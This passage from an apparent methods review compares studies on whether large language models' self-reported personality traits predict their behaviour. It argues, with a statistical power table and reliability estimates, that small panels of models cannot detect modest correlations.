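These results are compatible with those of Contreras and of Jung and colleagues. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* mainly examines whether one model's behaviour follows its stated intentions as the questions and settings change, while the other two studies examine whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently. Where the designs are most alike, with general questions asked in a separate conversation, all three studies found little agreement between self-reports and behaviour.

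The 11-model study also compares models with one another, but the results are very uncertain. For the targeted questions, the standardized coefficients ranged from −.03 to .38, and only one of the seven was significant. Some Big Five coefficients were larger. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected (.63), but openness was strongly related to implicit bias in the opposite direction to the one predicted (−.96). The paper suggests that self-reports could help people choose between models, but this needs much better evidence than the study provides.

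A small panel can easily miss a relationship between models. In Contreras's study, the intervals extend roughly .35 to .45 on either side of each correlation, and he estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The same calculation for other values, assuming independent models, gives:

| Correlation in the population | Chance of detecting it with 16 models | With 25 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
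|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 11% | 16% | 194 |
| .30 | 20% | 31% | 85 |
| .40 | 33% | 51% | 47 |
| .50 | 51% | 73% | 29 |

In people, personality scores correlate with specific behaviours at about .20. If the same were true of models, a study of 25 models would fail to detect the correlation five times out of six. The near-zero results for Responsiveness and Boldness are therefore compatible with validity as high as in people, or even considerably higher. The weak correlations among Jung and colleagues' 16 models are also inconclusive. Strong positive relationships are easier to rule out with these data, such as one between self-reported Guardedness and the human ratings across all 20 prompts.

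Noisy criteria make correlations even harder to detect. If the criterion has a reliability of .31, a true correlation of .40 would appear as about .22, and detecting it would take about 155 models. Collecting four times as many ratings per model would raise the reliability to about .64 and reduce the number of models needed to about 75. For a researcher who can't find another 80 models, paying for more ratings is the easier way to improve the study.
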